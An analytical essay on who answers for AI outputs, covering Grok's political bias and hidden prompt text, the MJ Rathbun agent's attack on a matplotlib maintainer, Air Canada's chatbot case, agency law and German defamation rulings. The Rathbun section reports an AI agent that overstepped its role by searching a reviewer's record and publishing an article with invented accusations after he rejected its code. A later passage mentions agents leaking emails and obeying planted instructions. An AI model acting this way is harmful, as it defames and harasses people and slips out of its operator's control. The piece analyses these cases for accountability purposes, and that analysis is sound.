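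Lawsuits may also reveal what outsiders have been unable to see. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) reports that former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it dismissed him for raising safety concerns. According to his complaint, he worried that Grok might fuel discrimination, and he worked on reassessing its political bias after the posts about Hitler. On 1 December, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported that the state had sued Musk personally, along with his companies, over images of children, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff. These are still only allegations, but written warnings from before the posts or images, if they exist, would be evidence of recklessness.

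### What the published prompts leave out

xAI did publish Grok's prompts on GitHub after the May incident, and this has been useful. The Times could rerun old prompts because there was a record of them, and Willison could read the line that xAI added on 15 July. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, reproduces changes that xAI made to Grok's prompt within a single week. Most users would never have noticed those changes from the answers alone.

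The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI discloses little about Grok's training data or the methods it uses to shape the model's behaviour. After the July incident, reporters who read the published prompt suspected the "politically incorrect" line, while xAI blamed three other lines that had come in through separate code. This suggests that the public file did not contain everything Grok was receiving. Publishing a prompt also doesn't prove that the company is running it. *Don’t Change My View* (2025) proposes a way for outsiders to monitor whether a system prompt is steering a model's opinions, by adapting a test designed to catch people who use someone else's prompt without permission.

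Retraining can change a chatbot's politics without any edit to the prompt. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, in conversations with users who had stated a political identity. Grok 3 took a position on abortion in 8 per cent or fewer of its answers to the opening question and the first follow-up pressing it to choose. Grok 4.3 gave substantially different answers and was more willing to answer conservatively. According to the audit, whether xAI intended the change is "not observable from the outside".

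In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the research studio Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University published a test of AI models' political choices. Each model had to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 per cent. The researchers used the API because the consumer apps refused to choose.

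They then repeated 30 of the races without web search. GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, while Grok declined to choose in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Grok's preference for Republicans therefore seems to have come largely from what it searched for and found. With search, it had cited a conservative Christian voting guide in 39 per cent of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent. Someone who read only the prompt could have missed this. A lopsided score is also weak evidence of intent. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT to be objective, yet the model behind it was even more one-sided than Grok.

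The researchers also noticed that a request to Grok's API carried about 1,240 extra tokens (roughly 900 words) that users could neither see nor remove. These may be political instructions or routine directions for using the search tool. xAI could settle the question by publishing them, and any rule on disclosing how companies steer their chatbots would have to cover such text.

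## The MJ Rathbun agent's attack on a volunteer programmer

In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer. The public didn't know who ran the agent, whereas people with questions about Grok's hidden text know to ask xAI. The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and denied having ordered or read it.

### A rejected code change

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. Volunteers like him review code changes proposed by strangers. AI tools had caused a surge in poor proposals, so the project accepted new code only if a human who understood the change was involved.

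The agent proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent in three places. In its own test, the running time fell by 36 per cent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for human beginners. He had found the improvement himself and had spent longer writing it up than making the change would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

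The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work unattended on someone's computer and use online accounts. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent searched his record and the wider internet for material, then published a roughly 1,100-word article about him on its blog. The article accused him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom" because an AI had made him feel insecure, and it presented invented details as fact.

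A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists the commands that fetched Shambaugh's profile and past contributions, under the note "Research the target". The search found a 25 per cent speed-up that Shambaugh had written and the project had accepted, and Rathbun based the charge of hypocrisy on it. Under "Counterattack", the post describes writing the article and linking to it from the closed proposal. It includes "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

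The agent later posted an apology, but the article stayed online and the agent kept proposing code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its article rather than his account. His estimate is only an impression, but it suggests that the attack persuaded some of the people who read it first.

### The operator's account

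In a statement quoted by Shambaugh, the operator calls the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, which kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They had it set its own reminders to look for projects, propose changes and answer comments. They also told it to keep a blog so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages.

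By this account, the operator supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually wrote something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the bad reaction to its article, they wrote "you should act more professional". The operator says they neither instructed the agent to attack Shambaugh nor reviewed the article. The statement does include the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but this appears between two denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not".

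The operator's instruction, "You respond, dont ask me", removed the step at which the operator would have had to approve or forbid the article, though it did not order the agent to attack anyone. An operator might write this because they were tired of notifications or because they preferred not to know what the agent was doing. The agent's earlier messages would help to show which. If the agent had already reported quarrels with other maintainers and received the same reply, the operator had a warning and ignored it.

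The operator's precautions are ambiguous too. Isolating an agent is ordinary security advice, though here it protected only the operator. Rotating providers is less common, and the operator said they did it to keep any one company from seeing everything the agent was doing. They may have wanted privacy, but the rotation also scattered the evidence across several companies.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". The operator also told the agent that "we had good intentions", but did not explain why they had left it running for six days after the article appeared.

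### A personality file with no order in it

An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a text file called SOUL.md, which works much like a system prompt. The operator published MJ Rathbun's file, which does not mention maintainers, rejected code or retaliation. It resembles the instruction to be a fierce partisan in the charity example. Like the dial in the 2025 cheating experiments, it let a person ask for a tendency without naming the act.

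Several lines in the file could still have led to the article. The file describes the agent as "a scientific programming God", which makes a rejection hard to accept. Its instructions are to have strong opinions, "call things out", and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". If the model saw the closing of its proposal as bullying, these lines encouraged it to retaliate. The file also instructs the agent to work things out before asking for help, and the operator's messages discouraged it from asking at all.

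The instructions about the blog may have mattered as much as the agent's personality. The operator had told the agent to blog often and document its dealings on GitHub, so writing publicly about a person who had turned down its code was close to its normal routine.

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training. Its "only real rule" is "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." That rule didn't prevent the article, just as general reminders about honesty didn't stop newer models from cheating at die rolls.

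Unlike an ordinary system prompt, the file is also something the agent can rewrite. OpenClaw's standard version invites the agent to update it as the agent learns who it is. An operator can therefore disown the instructions as well as the article, and this operator partly did. They could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed, and added that the agent had absorbed material from its early time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

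Two details in the file are weak evidence against that explanation. The free speech line misspells "amendment", which Shambaugh takes as a sign of a human writer. The "Don't stand down" line is the only one in his copy with curly apostrophes, and he takes the same apostrophes in the operator's statement as a sign that the operator used a word processor. An agent could have copied either feature from something it read, but they suggest that a person typed the two lines whose history the operator could not give. The file also required the agent to tell its user about any edit, so the operator's message history should show whether the agent reported one.

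### Shambaugh's three explanations

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving it. He gives a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed the attack, or saw it coming and approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an agent. In the first case, either the operator wrote a combative personality file or the file changed as the agent edited it. He thinks what happened was somewhere between the two, and that once the story spread, the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it.

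Shambaugh's best forensic evidence comes from GitHub's activity records, which a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract. He found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. He also tried to draw conclusions from the times of day when the account was active, but the agent was mostly answering other people, so the pattern seemed to reflect when Americans were online.

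| Evidence | If the agent acted alone | If the operator directed it | If a person posed as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of regular activity | Expected | Expected | Very unlikely |
| Long posts in quick succession, in a typical AI style | Expected | Expected | Possible with a chatbot's help |
| The article stayed up after the apology | Fits an absent operator | Fits one who wanted people to read it | Fits the same wish |
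| An apology and no further attacks | Fits | Fits a single grudge better than trolling | Fits a single grudge better than trolling |
| Six days of silence, then an anonymous statement | Fits embarrassment | Fits concealment | Fits concealment |

The strongest evidence, in the first two rows, shows that a machine produced the text. It is almost no help in determining whether a person asked for the text, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours. Ruling out a human posing as the agent would raise Shambaugh's estimate of the probability that the agent acted on its own only from 75 to 79 per cent.

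The evidence that the agent acted alone, rather than at its operator's direction, is mostly the operator's word and the lack of an obvious motive. One possible motive is money. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story drew wide attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and Rathbun's *About MJ Rathbun* page mentions earning cryptocurrency to pay for computing. But Shambaugh thinks strangers probably made the coin, and an operator planning to profit would have had to foresee that a quarrel over seven microseconds would become news.

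Hurt pride could have motivated the operator even without an audience. One of Shambaugh's readers, who signs as Évelyne, suggested that the operator was role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally and had the agent retaliate. She also thought the article was too different in tone from the agent's other posts.

The agent's own account is of little use. In a GitHub comment, it argued that its operator was less responsible because the guidance to get along with maintainers came only after the incident. This supports the operator's story, but the agent reported being told to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing", whereas the operator says they told it only to act more professionally. The agent also seemed to say that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh advised against giving the comment much weight, and an operator could instruct an agent to say that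 it had acted alone.

Shambaugh is probably right that the agent more likely acted on its own than on its operator's instructions. The file, the blog and the lack of supervision are enough to explain the article without an order, and the operator had very little to gain from attacking a little-known volunteer. There is not enough public evidence to settle whether the probability that the agent acted on its own should be 75 per cent or 60.

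### Feigned autonomy

An operator can feign an agent's autonomy by directing it in private and then presenting its actions as the agent's own idea. Simon Willison, the programmer who tested Grok's searches for Musk's views, raised this possibility on the day Shambaugh's first post appeared. In a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack unprompted, but added that it was "trivial to prompt your bot" into doing so while staying in full control. Daniel Feenberg also objected, in a comment under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

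If the operator had read about the closed proposal and typed "go after him", the public record would be identical. The agent would have run the same searches and published through the same account, at the same speed and in the same style. The operator could then have posted the agent's real personality file and left out the message.

Shambaugh points out that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an article when someone asks through their websites, which might suggest that directing an agent to write one is difficult. A reader signing as "ag" replied that nobody would ask for a hit piece, and that they would instead ask for an emotional response arguing against discrimination. If so, the operator could still deny having meant to request an attack, even if the full message history were available.

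The history would still be far better evidence than anything now public. The most important records are the operator's messages in the eight hours before the article and the dated versions of SOUL.md. Copies from the operator would prove little, because the operator could have edited them. The model providers may have more reliable copies. An agent normally sends its model the standing instructions and the recent conversation with each request, so the provider in use that night may have all the relevant messages and instructions, if it kept the data. In that case, rotating providers would have hidden less than the operator intended, though an investigator would first have to find out which provider to ask.

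Researchers could also give agents the same file, reject their code several hundred times and count the attacks. A low count would not prove that MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack, because even rare behaviour will turn up somewhere among enough agents, and Shambaugh says OpenClaw had reached hundreds of thousands of computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 agents each have a proposal rejected. If one in 10,000 attacks the reviewer unprompted, there will be ten unprompted attacks. If one operator in 20,000 orders an attack, there will be five more. Any particular attack is then twice as likely to be unprompted as ordered, although both kinds are very rare.

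The experiment could estimate only the first of those rates, and only roughly, because the underlying model is unknown. A high rate would support the operator's claim that they did not order the attack, but it would also mean the attack was foreseeable.

### Anonymity and autonomy as separate protections

The operator was anonymous and, if identified, could still say that the agent had acted alone. Anonymity mattered more, because it would have protected an operator who had ordered the attack just as well as one who knew nothing about it.

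In its coverage of the case, the technology news site Ars Technica published quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site admitted the mistake, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 comments followed the site's statement. A machine had produced the words in both cases, but the article carried the reporter's name, while readers angry about MJ Rathbun's attack had only a pseudonym to blame.

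The claim that the agent acted autonomously would matter more once somebody identified the operator. It could reduce the accusation from intent to carelessness, though carelessness may still be enough for liability where defamation law requires only negligence. The claim also shaped how people described the attack while the operator was unknown. The AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* page, following Shambaugh's report, attributes the attack to an "autonomous AI coding agent" and states that the operator and the model were not identified.

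The operator's anonymity also made it harder to believe the claim that the agent had acted on its own. Shambaugh counts the anonymity as evidence that the operator directed the attack, since an anonymous person cannot easily prove an innocent account. Still, an innocent person might hide for fear of an online mob. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt.

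In a comment on GitHub, the agent defended operators more generally, asking what they can do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". An operator can switch the agent off. Shambaugh asked this one to do so, and the agent's GitHub account went quiet. The agent had kept running for six days, which shows that the operator did little about the article once it was out, though not that they had wanted it written.

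Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy makes little difference, because harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace either way. That is true for the victim, but autonomy matters more to anyone choosing a remedy. A scheme that ties each agent to a known owner would have ended the operator's anonymity, but the operator could still have said that the agent acted alone. Testing that claim would require records of what the operator told the agent.

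### Other agents and their owners in 2026

The same ambiguity had already appeared on Moltbook. The blog Astral Codex Ten described an agent called Eudaemon that recommended a messaging app for agents, which its human user had built. The blog suggested that the cause was excessive loyalty, "maybe with a side of direct human puppeteering". An agent that knows about its user's project might promote it without being told to, much as Grok looked up Musk's opinions, and the user would benefit whether or not they had given an order.

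404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that Moltbook had badly configured its database, which let strangers post as any agent on the site. This gave operators another excuse, because while the database was open they could truthfully say that somebody else might have written a post. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of Moltbook's activity. He lists this as support for the theory that a human posed as the agent, but notes that the figure may include people who prompted real agents. If so, it is at least as good evidence that an operator directed the agent to attack.

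By July, lawyers were treating the excuse as a general problem. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) discuss a Stanford white paper on what they call the "phantom agent" framework, and ask whether a developer, deployer or user can use the system's autonomy as a defense when it causes harm.

On 14 November, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked online whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. Matias (2026) cited the Rathbun case and expected both directed and unintentional harassment to become more common. A collection could help distinguish the two. One attack by one agent is weak evidence of what its operator wanted, but if several agents run by the same person each attacked someone who had crossed that person, coincidence would be hard to believe. However, investigators would have to know that the agents shared an operator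 to notice the pattern.

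## Air Canada's chatbot and agency law

A company whose chatbot answers customers on its own website can't stay anonymous, as MJ Rathbun's operator could. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong information, the company has to argue that it is not responsible for what the chatbot said. Air Canada made this argument in a small-claims case about a refund and lost.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Before booking a flight from Vancouver, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions and applied for the reduction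 within a week, but the airline's staff said it did not allow such claims. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada told the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and found this "remarkable". Because this was Rivers's reading of an argument the airline never explained, the case is weak evidence that Air Canada planned to blame its chatbot.

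Rivers answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care but had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know which part to trust. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

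Nobody suggested that Air Canada wanted its chatbot to mislead passengers. Rivers did not have to consider the airline's intent, because negligence does not depend on it. The same facts would not have been enough for Moffatt to prove fraud.

### When one person's act counts as another's

Rivers treated the chatbot as part of a website, so he did not need agency law, the rules on when one person's acts count as another's. The standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, whose official wording appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, writes in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that the basic doctrines are similar across common-law countries. These doctrines are easiest to follow if, in the charity example, a human aide working for the campaign writes the replies first and the AI agent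 takes over later.

An agency relationship arises when one person shows another that they want the other to act for them and under their control, and the other agrees. The test is how a reasonable person would interpret their words and conduct. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, applies this test to Henry II and concludes that the men who killed Becket were the king's agents, even if he never meant them to do it. This test is stricter on the speaker than Camp's test for deniability, which requires only one reasonable innocent reading. In agency law, a listener who reasonably picks the guilty reading can become the speaker's agent, even if that reading is mistaken.

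If the campaign controls an account, a line in the account's profile saying that it does not speak for the campaign will not change the relationship between them. Kleinberger compares such disclaimers to hanging a sign on a pig and calling it a horse.

Paying for speech is legally safer when the payer does not control it. DeMott describes *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a woman sued over an online message that accused her of owning looted paintings. A sponsor had given the website's operator $8,000, but the court held that the sponsor was not his principal, because their agreement gave the sponsor no right to control what he published. A donor who funds a smear bot but leaves every decision to its operator would have the same defence. The Bush campaign's position on the Horton ad also depended on having had no say in it.

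An agent has actual authority for an act if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. This includes steps the task requires. H2O's *Agency Law* (2025), an open casebook, gives the example of an assistant who receives $5 to fetch a coffee but buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the boss's account, probably without authority. The casebook also reprints a 2009 Nebraska Supreme Court decision, under which an agent given a task without specific directions may use reasonable discretion over the details. But the court held that a son who could sign his mother's nursing-home admission papers could not sign a form giving up her right to sue, because that form was optional.

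An aide told to "win the arguments" therefore has authority to write sharp replies, but probably not to invent a theft. If the aide knows that "win" is the campaign's code for "lie", the aide does have that authority, because under the Restatement the principal's words carry any meaning that the agent knows the principal attaches to them. A hint that the aide understands can thus give the same authority as an explicit order, though the rival still has to prove that the campaign gave the hint.

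Apparent authority covers some of the cases where the rival cannot prove that the campaign authorised the replies. It exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. If the replies came from the campaign's official account, readers could reasonably take them as the campaign's. DeMott suspects that many cases decided on this ground involve principals who did authorise the act and "opportunistically" denied it once they regretted the result.

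A looser association with a company is not enough to bind it. In another of DeMott's cases, a man with an email address at a company's domain bought old railcars and paid with a bad cheque for $115,757.36. The seller could not recover from the company, because having an email address there does not show that someone may buy railcars on its behalf.

An anonymous account gives outsiders nothing to rely on, but the Restatement also covers hidden principals. A hidden principal cannot use private instructions to reduce the agent's authority below what it would reasonably seem to be if the principal were known. If courts applied this rule to machines, an operator could not escape a deal by pointing to a hidden system prompt that forbade the agent to make promises. The rule does little for the target of a smear, who has made no deal.

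A principal can also approve an act afterwards. The law calls this ratification and treats the act as authorised from the start. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires the principal to make "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act while knowing all the relevant facts. A press office that defends the charity post after learning that it is false comes close to ratifying it, but one that defends the post before asking where it came from probably does not. The knowledge requirement favours principals who do not read what their agents write, and MJ Rathbun's operator says they did not.

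### What employers answer for and are taken to know

Employers have fewer excuses, because they are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs. That scope covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It doesn't cover what lawyers call a frolic, when an employee goes off on a course of conduct that isn't meant to serve the employer at all. For example, a campaign aide who makes up a theft to help the campaign win is still acting within the scope of the job, even if nobody asked for the lie, but one who uses the campaign's account to attack a former landlord is on a frolic.

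Under this rule, to escape liability for the February 2025 change to Grok's prompt, xAI would have to show that the employee who made it was not trying to serve the company, not just that the employee acted without asking. Babuschkin's account suggests that the employee was trying to serve the company. The rule covers only workers whose methods the employer has the right to control, so a campaign that hires an independent consultancy can more easily deny responsibility.

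A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025) gives the example of a shop that hires a pizza driver it knows likes to drive blindfolded. A campaign that picks an agent known for smearing people is in a similar position. That choice may be only weak evidence that the campaign wanted a smear, but it is strong evidence of negligence if the campaign knew the agent's record.

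The law usually treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, if the knowledge matters to the agent's duties. If the aide had read the charity's accounts and seen that no money was missing, the campaign could not plead ignorance. Trans-Lex's *Attribution of knowledge to principal* (2020), part of a collection of international business law principles, calls that plea a misuse of the agency.

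A principal could instead keep the agent ignorant so that it innocently repeats a falsehood, which is a form of intent laundering. Under *Ludgater v. Love*, an old English case cited in the treatise chapter *Of Notice To An Agent*, a principal who hides facts from an agent for this purpose is liable for deceit, even if the agent believed the statement.

The treatise gives a less definite answer for cases where nobody planned a deception and an agent says in good faith what the principal knows to be untrue. An AI agent could easily produce this situation. The campaign's treasurer may know from the charity's accounts that no money was stolen, while the model, which has never seen them, makes up the theft.

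### Tool or employee?

Kleinberger states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent. DeMott agrees, because an agent must be a person who can hold rights and owe obligations. In her view, an "electronic agent" is the instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. A program therefore cannot go on a "frolic", the legal term for an agent leaving the principal's business to pursue purposes of its own. If it malfunctions unexpectedly, the user is in the same position as with any other faulty equipment.

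Legislatures have largely settled that a business cannot get out of a contract by saying it did not know what its bot had agreed to. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing.

Treating the AI agent as a tool is in one way harder on the campaign than treating it as an employee. The post counts directly as the campaign's own words, as the chatbot's answer counted as Air Canada's, regardless of the agent's authority or the scope of its job. But whoever is responsible for words typed on a typewriter normally also had the thought behind them, whereas an AI agent writes sentences that nobody at the campaign had in mind. The campaign could therefore accept that the words were its own and still deny that anyone there knew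 they were false.

If the law treats the AI agent as an employee, the campaign is liable for the agent's wrongs, but only if the agent has committed one. Deceit, for example, requires a speaker who knows that a statement is false or does not care whether it is true. When a human aide lies, the aide commits deceit and the campaign is liable. If a machine has no state of mind, no one may have committed deceit when it makes the same statement. A campaign that wanted a lie told would then have a legal reason to use a machine instead of an aide.

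In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) try to close this gap by proposing factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they hold that the law can assign intent and responsibility without making AI systems legal persons. This could help someone harmed by an agent, since the missing state of mind would no longer defeat the claim. But it would not show whether the campaign had wanted the harm, because the agent would appear just as purposeful either way.

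### Judging the people behind the machine

Ayres and Balkin call AI programs "risky agents without intentions." They want courts to judge the people who design and use these programs by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care, which avoids the question of what the machine intended. They argue that using an AI agent in place of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care.

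Courts already have two ways to handle cases where they cannot tell what someone intended, and Ayres and Balkin would apply both to AI programs. The first is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to ignore intention and compare the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, as negligence law does.

In ordinary tort law, people count as intending a result if they act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. At the rates of disinformation that El and Zou found, several hundred replies would almost certainly contain some, but not necessarily a lie about this particular charity, so the campaign could deny intending that lie. Under Ayres and Balkin's presumption, the campaign would be presumed to intend the lie if it was foreseeable.

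They also argue that the usual reason for requiring a guilty state of mind does not apply to AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and no fear of speaking. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to prove that the speaker had some understanding that the words were threatening, because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may keep quiet.

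But the person who runs the program may be. If carelessness were enough to make a campaign liable for its agent's words but not for the candidate's own, the campaign would take a greater legal risk by using the agent than by posting the same sentence itself. That extra risk may be fair when the campaign publishes hundreds of replies that nobody has read, but its justification must address the operator's freedom to speak as well as the machine's. Ayres and Balkin consider the audience's right to hear the speech, and reply that this right does not protect human liars either. In defamation cases, the Constitution limits when courts can impose liability for carelessness, because the fault a plaintiff must prove depends partly on whether the plaintiff is a public figure.

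The proposal keeps the ordinary rules of defamation for people who write prompts, with some additions. Someone who designs a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, "whether or not it is true", should count as having acted with actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. That would cover a campaign whose prompt included a rule about casting doubt on the charity, if the rival is a public figure and the rule was aimed at him. A campaign that wrote only "win the arguments" would have to show that it had taken reasonable care.

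Their prompter decides what to ask for and then whether to publish the answer. A campaign whose agent posts without approval makes only the first decision. The most natural way to extend their argument is to treat the choice to let the agent post without review as the second decision, and to ask whether that choice was reasonable given the agent's error rate.

### Developers as shadow principals

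Parties other than the campaign also steer its agent. The legal scholar Christina Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that developers have "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over agents that are supposed to act for their users. Three months earlier, Stocker and Lehr (2025) had used the term "shadow principals" for platforms and advertisers as well as developers, in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

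The Restatement allows an agent to have several principals if they appoint the agent together or if the agent tells each of them about the others. A developer's influence fits neither arrangement, because the user has not agreed to share the agent and may not know its loyalties are divided. Lee thinks lawmakers should adapt agency law to deal with developers rather than abandon it.

Shadow principals let the campaign and the developer blame each other. If the model smeared the charity because its training had made it combative, the campaign could honestly blame the developer. The developer could reply that the agent was speaking for the campaign. Running the campaign's prompt on several companies' models would help show who was right. If only the campaign's model produced smears, its training would be the likelier cause, although the campaign might have chosen that model because it was combative.

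A developer could also hide its own intent behind its customers. If it trained a model to favour a politician, thousands of agents might repeat that preference while appearing to speak for their users, who wouldn't know they were passing it on. Something like this already happens in shopping. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of the 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

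Cheong and colleagues are more sceptical than Lee about agency law. They argue that it presupposes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users all control part of what an AI agent does. The agent cannot owe anyone loyalty, and the threat of liability cannot deter it, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. An earlier draft, *Agents Aren’t Agents*, rejects the idea of treating the machine as a subagent of the company that provides it, because a subagent must be personally liable. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying the problems, but doubts that its usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that act so fast and make decisions that are so hard to interpret.

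Many of these objections concern whether users can trust their agents. They matter less to the rival, who needs a defendant able to pay. The threat of a lawsuit can deter the campaign even if it has no effect on the agent.

Two of the objections do help a principal who wants to deny responsibility. With so many companies involved, it can be hard to prove which of them caused the post, and strangers can take over an agent through what it reads. Cheong and colleagues describe tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents disclosed 124 emails to a non-owner who had made the request sound urgent. Agents also followed hostile instructions that someone had put in a document outsiders could edit. A campaign could therefore claim, perhaps truthfully, that a prankster had planted the smear about the charity. A record of everything the agent had read before posting would usually show whether the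 claim was true.

### Which denials survive

| What the campaign says | When agency law defeats it | When it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| "The machine did it, not us" | In contract disputes, and where negligence is enough | Where the wrong requires intent or knowledge |
| "That is not what we told it to do" | When the smear was a reasonable reading of the instruction | When the instruction was vague and nobody can prove a code |
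| "We didn't know it was false" | When an aide knew, or the campaign kept the agent ignorant on purpose | When the machine made it up and nobody checked |
| "It isn't our agent" | When the campaign controls it, whatever the label | When the campaign only paid, or nobody can trace the agent |
| "The screenshot is fake" | Never, because this is a question of evidence | Until someone proves that the post appeared |

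Rivers read the first denial into Air Canada's argument, and California has since barred a version of it by statute (Civil Code section 1714.46). It is already a poor defence for an identified company accused of carelessness. A campaign accused of deliberate lying can defend itself better by admitting responsibility for the agent and denying only that anyone there wanted the lie or knew about it. Agency law does not remove that defence, although Ayres and Balkin's proposal would remove much of it.

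None of these rules helps a victim who cannot find the principal. Shruti Rajagopalan points out, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable human behind it, so Rajagopalan considers enforcement a more important problem than legal personhood. Shambaugh could not find the agent's operator for six days, and even then the operator did not give a name.

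The Air Canada case offers some help when the principal is known but will not produce its records. The airline gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that any such evidence would not have supported its case, and accepted the figure of about $380 each way that Moffatt said a representative had quoted. A court could draw the same conclusion about a campaign that withheld its agent's prompts and logs. But a court can draw this conclusion only when a party has no good explanation for the missing evidence, and a campaign that never kept logs has one unless the law required it to keep them.

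## Defamation rulings on chatbot statements in Germany and the United States

A campaign that accepts responsibility for its agent can still argue that nobody in the campaign knew the charity claim was false. That argument can decide an American defamation suit, but it makes no difference if the rival sues for an injunction in Germany.

### Campact v. xAI

On 6 August 2025, Grok replied in German to a user on X with a list of organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state money. The list included the campaigning association Campact, which Grok said got a high share of its funds from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and applied for an injunction.

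The Hamburg Regional Court granted the injunction on 23 September without an oral hearing (LG Hamburg, 2025). The judges required xAI to support Grok's claim because it damaged Campact's reputation, and xAI offered no support. They held that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on an account it runs, even though an AI had written the post. They expected readers to give Grok's claims particular weight because Grok describes its answers as based on facts.

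The interim order forbids xAI to repeat the claim. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI could still contest the order, and the main proceedings were pending. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* lists the order's status as unknown.

### Google's search summaries in Munich

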